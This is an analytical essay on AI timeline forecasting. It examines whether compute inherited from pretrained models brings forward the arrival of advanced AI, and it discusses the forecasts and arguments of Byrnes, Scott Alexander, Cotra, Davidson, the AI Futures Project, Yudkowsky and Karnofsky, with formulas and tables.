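Byrnes also doubts that the new method would benefit from what a language model has learned. Language models get their abilities by imitating human text, whereas people usually ask about a remark they don't understand instead of repeating it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to imitate created their own. He expects brain-like AI to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and to go well past human level soon after reaching it.

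The weakest part of the estimate is the step from the compute needed to run a brain to the compute needed to train one. Byrnes says the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models, and that he has no great explanation for the gap. It could mean that a far better algorithm exists. It could also mean that evolution did much of the brain's training in advance. The genome is too small to hold a trained network, but it could hold good settings and instincts that took a very long search to find.

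Other estimates are much higher. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes discusses a forecast that puts a human lifetime at about 10²⁴ FLOP, then multiplies this by roughly 1,000 because computer algorithms may learn less efficiently than brains. This gives 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 50,000 times his later guess. At that scale, training a successor to language models would take more compute than any training run that existed in early 2025, so an old model that could shorten the training would be useful.

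Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* raised several other objections in the comments:

- The first working versions would be inefficient. One commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a large cluster to train a weaker system that automates much of AI research. In that case the existing data centres would matter at the start, and developers might combine the new method with language models.
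- Developers could add imitation even if brains don't use it. A brain-like system might do better after 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data.
- Evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain may therefore depend on something like twenty separate discoveries, and researchers who had found only some of them would have a costly or mediocre system.
- Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well but not much better. That could mean that current designs are already near a common limit.
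- FLOP may be the wrong unit. Gaming chips reach their top speed on large, regular blocks of numbers, while the brain's signals are scattered and need a great deal of movement in and out of memory.

Byrnes answers the second objection by imagining a person with an extra module that made them repeat whatever they heard, which he thinks would get in the way of understanding. But he also says that learning to predict what other people would say is clearly useful, and a language model's pretraining consists of prediction. A very different network might have no use for the model's weights but could still learn from its text or conversation. His reply is therefore a stronger argument against copying a language model's behaviour than against learning from one.

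His reply to the third objection is more persuasive. Language models might still outperform an incomplete successor at everything it can do, so hardly anybody would notice it until it was nearly finished. It would then seem to arrive suddenly, although the research had been gradual.

The comparison with Mamba and RWKV is of little help in judging Byrnes's proposal, because these networks also learn mainly by predicting the next token. He expects a different way of learning, which has no good prototype. He describes the existing simulations of the cortex as toy models with no practical use. The brain shows that a machine can learn a great deal from little data, but not how much arithmetic a chip would need to do the same. Learning from less data can take more compute if the system processes each example for longer.

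### Would a new paradigm continue where language models stop?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common view that advanced AI is no cause for worry because it needs a new paradigm, which must be far away. He argues that the next big discovery could come soon, that developers could scale it up at once because they already have the chips, and that progress would continue from wherever language models had stopped. If so, the best forecast would be to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can reach advanced AI themselves.

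For the timing, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, which says that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next discovery of that size in about nine years. His figures fit a simple formula. If *a* years have passed since the last discovery, the chance of having to wait more than *t* years for the next is

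*a* / (*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a discovery within three years. The same formula gives very different answers for other entries in his list of past discoveries:

| Last discovery of the required size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
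| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The result depends mainly on how big a discovery one thinks is needed, and people disagree about that. Even for a discovery the size of the transformer, there is a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years. Alexander's list also includes only discoveries that led to today's language models, chosen in hindsight. The next discovery of that size might solve a different problem without providing the missing ability.

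He treats Lindy's Law as an upper limit on the wait, because far more people now work on AI and AI systems can help them. Both are good reasons to expect a shorter wait than the formula gives, but they don't guarantee one. He has good grounds for his more modest conclusion that someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary can't be confident it is decades away.

Alexander says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that developers won't have to build everything again. This argument is about hardware, which developers can reuse for a new method, but the old language models don't reduce the computation needed to train that method from scratch. If a company's chips can do 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, they can train a method that needs 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. A method that needs 10²⁹ FLOP would take the same chips 27 years.

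So Alexander's conclusion could hold even if every old model became useless, as long as the new method needed no more compute than developers could supply. It doesn't support the idea that pretraining is a prerequisite. It also assumes that a lack of chips held earlier methods back. But world models lack enough video for training, and an agent that learns from real laboratories or customers has to wait for their responses, however many chips it has.

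Alexander next argues that leading companies won't risk a new method while the old one still improves, and will turn to the available alternatives once progress stalls. This may oversimplify what they do. Transformer reports work on world models at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and says that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Such research should make a later switch easier, and could also bring one about before language models stall.

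There is some truth in the idea that a new method would start where the old one stopped, but part of the reason is trivial, since companies switch when the new method becomes better. The switch can also bring a jump in performance, as it did when Google moved to neural translation. Alexander's argument doesn't show that progress would continue at the same rate after a switch, and Byrnes expects it to be far faster.

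### Language models as the inventors

Today's models might also contribute to a successor by discovering it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer, points out that even if scaling a language model doesn't solve a problem such as learning continuously after training, the model could invent the solution, as a human researcher would. He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks models will have difficulty moving beyond the current paradigm. Byrnes likewise expects them to be useful research tools, in the same category as search engines and programming libraries.

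Transformer reports that others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Even then, a new paradigm may be harder for these systems to find than many other results, because a training method can look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Byrnes adds that his main worry is what happens after the switch to a new paradigm, and that it would change little if language models made the discovery.

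If a language model found the successor, the successor would inherit know-how from it but not training compute. The discovery might have come much later without that model, but a newcomer who read the published method wouldn't have to train a language model first.

The kind of successor that appears might also depend on who or what invents it. A research agent can test a change to an existing model in hours, while a method that starts from random weights may produce nothing useful until after a long training run. Agents that have to show results on a limited budget will therefore tend to find methods that keep the pretrained model, even if a better method exists that would discard it.

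## Inherited compute in forecasting models of AI timelines

A forecaster using a compute-requirement timeline model predicts when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much compute its training will take and how fast the compute used in the largest training runs is growing. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP and the largest run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will reach the requirement in ln(1,000) / ln(4), or about five, years.

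The compute requirement in a forecast could be the total needed to train a model from scratch, or only the compute a developer must add to existing models. The best-known forecasts mostly imply a from-scratch total. The choice hardly affects the forecast date when the target is distant, but it matters more when developers already have most of the compute they need.

### Cotra's biological anchors

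In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how many weights a network would need to match the human brain and how many examples it would take to train one, then calculated the compute for the whole training run. Other estimates, or anchors, used different starting points, such as all the computation that animals' brains did during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being far too low.

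Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years. She also expected compute to get cheaper and companies to spend more on it. Her median forecast was about 2050.

This requirement is the total compute for training from scratch, because a brain-sized network trained on a full set of examples reuses nothing from an older model. Cotra described it as the compute "required to train a transformative model using contemporary ML methods", in a passage that Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

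The forecast can include a change of method as part of the steady fall in the compute requirement. Cotra also considered methods unrelated to modern machine learning. She argued that once developers can afford one route to advanced AI, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one, so the forecast can still give a useful median.

### Effective compute and Davidson's model

Forecasters combine better algorithms and more compute in a single quantity, effective compute:

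effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If 2025 software gets as much out of one FLOP as 2020 software got out of ten, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2025 counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. The requirement can then stay fixed while effective compute grows towards it.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy bases a forecast on this quantity. Davidson's best guess was that an AI would need 10³² effective FLOP to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and 10³⁶ to do all of them. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, going from 20% to 100% takes eight years. Davidson then accounted for some bottlenecks and for how partly capable AI would help research and the economy, which reduced the time to about five years. When Davidson varied the assumptions in many simulations, the median was about three years.

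Davidson's requirement is also a total for training from scratch. It is the compute that experts in 2020 would have needed to train such an AI, given a few years to experiment. The simulation compares this requirement with the effective compute in the largest single training run, so earlier runs don't count towards it.

Counting inherited compute would change the forecasts very little. Even if all 10³² FLOP behind the earlier AI carried over, a developer would still need 99.99% of the required compute. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the saving is less than an hour. A model trained two years before the final one would have a tenth of its effective compute, and reusing all of that would save about a month.

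Davidson explicitly limits the forecast to improvements within the current approach, excluding new paradigms. He treats any new algorithm or training stage as a gain in software efficiency.

The growth rate of effective compute mattered far more. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports John Crox's comparison of the two forecasts with later data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and software efficiency threefold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

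### Later models

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, simulates how companies invest in chips and divide them between training and running AI. It takes its training compute requirement from the biological anchors approach, so the requirement is probably again the total for training a model from scratch. *GATE* accounts for new methods through research that makes algorithms more efficient.

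The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead extrapolates from existing models to estimate the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder it forecasts. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group extrapolates in three ways: by the length of the coding tasks models can do, by their developers' revenue, and by how much they speed up software engineers (coding uplift).

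A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in 2026 that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months if each doubling takes five months.

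That calculation doesn't use FLOP. The group's full model does use effective compute, but it fits the requirement to the progress of real models, whose developers reused weights, logs and synthetic data. The resulting requirement is a point on a trend that already includes whatever help developers were getting from earlier models, rather than a from-scratch total or an amount of added compute. The forecast should work as long as developers keep getting about as much help, but the trend might no longer apply after a reset.

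The latest version also simulates the leading company's training run, because better software often helps only after the company has trained a model with it. This somewhat slows the predicted progress after the Automated Coder. Another forecaster in the group, Eli Lifland, expects that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on.

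The AI Futures Project increasingly doubts that one number for training compute, the central quantity in its forecasts, can determine what a model is able to do. Even so, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the following update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a much simpler model that still leaves large uncertainties. It names the two main ones as how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. The model's gain in software efficiency by 2035 ranges from a thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold. By comparison, R1-Zero's total compute was only 28 times the compute DeepSeek added in its last stage.

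### Compute-equivalent gain and double counting

To include post-training in effective compute, forecasters need to convert its improvements into an equivalent increase in training compute. Davidson and co-authors proposed a measure for this in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If fine-tuning a model helps as much as training it with ten times the compute, the gain is 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the 2023 estimates as usually between 5 and 30 for a single post-training innovation, and also lists a gain of roughly 10 for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

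Compute-equivalent gains measure improvement relative to the original compute, so they are easy to misuse when post-training itself takes a lot of compute. Suppose a base model took 1 unit of compute and later training took 5.7, about the proportions of Composer 2.5. If the later training has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the finished model is as good as one with 10 units of ordinary pretraining. A forecaster who takes the total of 6.7 from a database and multiplies it by 10 gets 67 instead, counting the later training twice, as compute and as an efficiency gain. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that error moves a forecast by almost ten months.

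Relative to all the compute used, the gain in this example is only a factor of 1.5 (10 ÷ 6.7). The same mistake would hardly matter for R1-Zero, because its RL added less than 4% to the compute.

Distillation can cause a similar error. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the small model's training gives a roughly 33-fold gain in efficiency. A newcomer who had to train BERT first would need 103% of BERT's compute and end up with a slightly worse model. A forecaster who includes the 33-fold gain in software progress and then subtracts inherited compute from the compute requirement counts the same saving twice.

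The gain from distillation also doesn't extend to building models more capable than any that exist. Epoch AI points out that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't provide a way to exceed them with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Double counting could explain part of the very fast software progress researchers have measured, but probably not all of it. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article, guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Researchers in some of the studies behind this guess tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found rapid progress.

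### How much earlier an existing base brings the date

With *I* again standing for inherited compute and *A* for added compute, suppose that the budget for a training run grows by a factor *g* each year. A developer without the base must wait until the budget reaches *I* + *A*. A developer who already has the base must wait only until it reaches *A*. The difference in years is

ln((*I* + *A*) / *A*) / ln(*g*)

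R1-Zero's total compute was about 28 times its added compute. With *g* = 4, its base brings the date forward by ln(28) / ln(4), or 2.4 years. Composer 2.5's total compute was 1.18 times its added compute, so its base brings the date forward by about six weeks.

The figure for R1-Zero is sensitive to DeepSeek's chip-hours. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the RL behind R1 at 20% of pretraining, which would have given a figure of 1.3 years.

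Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier training compute was growing fourfold a year. Crox's figures give 3.6-fold growth, and a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* uses the size of the largest training clusters to calculate a twelvefold increase every two years, or about 3.5-fold a year. At 3.5-fold a year, the bases equal 2.7 years and seven weeks of growth, respectively. All these estimates rest on data and plans from 2025 or earlier, and one AI Futures forecaster wrote in 2026 that he now expected more investment in AI hardware.

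If compute grew more slowly, inheriting an old base would save more time. According to the same comment, the largest cluster might grow only 25-fold between 2026 and 2030, or 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, R1-Zero's base would be equivalent to about four years of compute growth, and Composer 2.5's to about ten weeks.

The formula assumes that the base model has already been trained. This is realistic for a company that downloads an open model, but DeepSeek pretrained R1-Zero's base itself. Its compute budget therefore already covered 96% of the total, and it didn't have to wait 2.4 years for the other 4%.

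A developer that pays for everything can train the two stages one after the other, as soon as its budget for a single run covers the larger stage. This brings the date forward by

ln((*I* + *A*) / larger of *I* and *A*) / ln(*g*)

compared with waiting until one budget covers both. The larger stage is at least half of the total, so at *g* = 4 the gain is never more than six months, and the time needed for another run reduces it further.

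| Model | Total ÷ added compute | Gain if the base is free | Gain if the developer paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 57 | 2.9 years | 5 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 28 | 2.4 years | 10 days |
| Grok 4, if split evenly | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Composer 2.5 | 1.18 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Free base models can thus let followers catch up years earlier, but they do much less to bring forward the date when the first developer succeeds, because someone has to train the first base model that is good enough. If none exists yet, that developer still has more pretraining to do, and the added compute should include it.

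The formula also assumes that all the inherited compute carries over. If a newcomer could reach the same result with less compute, the total in the formula should be that smaller amount, *N*. If only 20% of the compute in R1-Zero's base carried over, the gain would fall from 2.4 years to 1.3.

Software progress also reduces the value of a base model as it ages. If efficiency improves threefold a year in both training stages, effective budgets grow about 10.7-fold a year, and R1-Zero gains 1.4 years from its inherited base. If that base had been two years old, a newcomer could have matched it with a ninth of the compute, and the gain would have been about seven months.

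Finally, compute has to be the limiting factor. If developers are waiting for suitable RL problems or for experiments to finish, an existing base model may save compute without bringing the date forward.

### The same budgets after a reset

If no training compute carries over after a reset, the forecast date depends only on how much compute the new method requires. Suppose the largest affordable training run is 10²⁷ FLOP and this limit grows fourfold a year.

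| The new method's requirement | Wait before developers can afford it |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | none |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | none |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 3.3 years |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 6.6 years |

These waits start today and assume that somebody already knows the method. If somebody discovers it after the date in the table, the wait lasts until the discovery. For a method that needs as little compute as Byrnes expects, a compute forecast therefore gives almost no information about timing.

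Losing the old models may cause little delay. Suppose the old method would need 10²⁹ FLOP in total and developers have a model trained with 10²⁷. With full carry-over, they still need 99% of the total, so starting from scratch with a new method that also needed 10²⁹ FLOP would delay them by less than three days. A new method that needed a tenth as much would bring the date forward by 1.7 years, even though developers could reuse none of their trained models.

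A reset causes a long delay only if the old method fails and the new one needs a lot of compute or is hard to find. As long as the old method can reach the goal, a new one can only bring the date forward. Switching would mean a serious loss if the old method were nearly finished, but developers would then have no reason to switch. For example, if a further 10²⁶ FLOP of RL on an existing base would be enough, developers can run it now instead of waiting another 3.3 years for a new method that needs 10²⁹ FLOP.

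Cotra and Davidson never counted old weights towards the compute requirement, so their forecasts need no correction for lost weights. The forecasts could still be badly wrong about how much compute the new method needs.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks forecasters can't know this requirement. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters from 1988 onwards. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. He thinks forecasters have a good graph of only the first.

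Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, so knowing how much a brain uses would help little in estimating how much an AI needs.

Cotra's forecast allows for better algorithms by assuming that the compute requirement halves steadily, but Yudkowsky replies that researchers will find a different approach rather than simply make the same one more efficient. He tests the steady halving against the past and finds two of its implications implausible. By his reckoning, it implies that methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that methods from 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

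Later evidence supports him on language models. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000. That is a very long extrapolation, and the modern transformer includes improvements made after GPT-2, but the true factor at GPT-2's scale is probably far above two. A forecaster who had measured the transformer's advantage in small experiments would have greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales.

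Karnofsky replies that Yudkowsky misread the forecast's purpose. Both there and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the compute estimate as a soft upper limit. If a known method would work with enough compute, advanced AI should arrive by roughly the time developers can afford that compute, and a better method would bring it sooner. Cotra expected the forecast to be too early in the short term, when data and testing might cause delays, and too late in the long term, when somebody would probably have found another method.

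He also doubts that a new paradigm will be dominant by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and he suspects that earlier paradigms changed more often because they were making less progress. In 2026, Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened yet.

Yudkowsky disputes the upper limit, arguing that the known method may not work at any scale. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would be a strong contender, given decades of further innovation. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3, but their developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how far pretraining alone would have gone.

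A reader of Karnofsky's reply suggested that the limit could also fail if developers could afford the compute but lacked the data or practice environments to use it. Another reader answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth of that to have 2,000 professionals produce data for five years. The market in RL environments suggests that money helps, though developers can't buy everything they need quickly.

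New training stages on pretrained models fit Karnofsky's argument well. They changed the method substantially without making the old models useless. The total compute needed to train from scratch with the current recipe works as an upper limit, since a developer needs less if they have a suitable base model or find a method that uses less compute. Yudkowsky offered mixture-of-experts networks as an example of a technique that might change how much compute AI needs, though he doubted they would succeed. Even these became an ordinary gain in efficiency, and some developers built them from existing dense models.

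But these new training stages also make a precise compute requirement less meaningful, as Yudkowsky would expect. A total of 10²⁷ FLOP could be almost all pretraining or mostly RL, and models trained in these two ways could have very different abilities. Cotra could hardly have specified the right mixture in 2020, before large-scale RL for reasoning existed.

The mixture also affects how forecasters should respond when one kind of training stalls. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that anyone who expected advanced AI soon because of progress in pretraining should expect it later if that progress has ended. One commenter replied that pretraining only has to go far enough for base models with RL to automate AI research. On that view, forecasters need to know how much more RL a given base model needs, which none of these forecasts estimates. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell again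 in 2026, which weakened the case that progress in pretraining had ended.

Yudkowsky was also right that Cotra's 2050 median was probably too late, though not for the reason he stressed. He argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to reach advanced AI, researchers would find something better first. So far, deep learning has instead improved much faster than Cotra expected.
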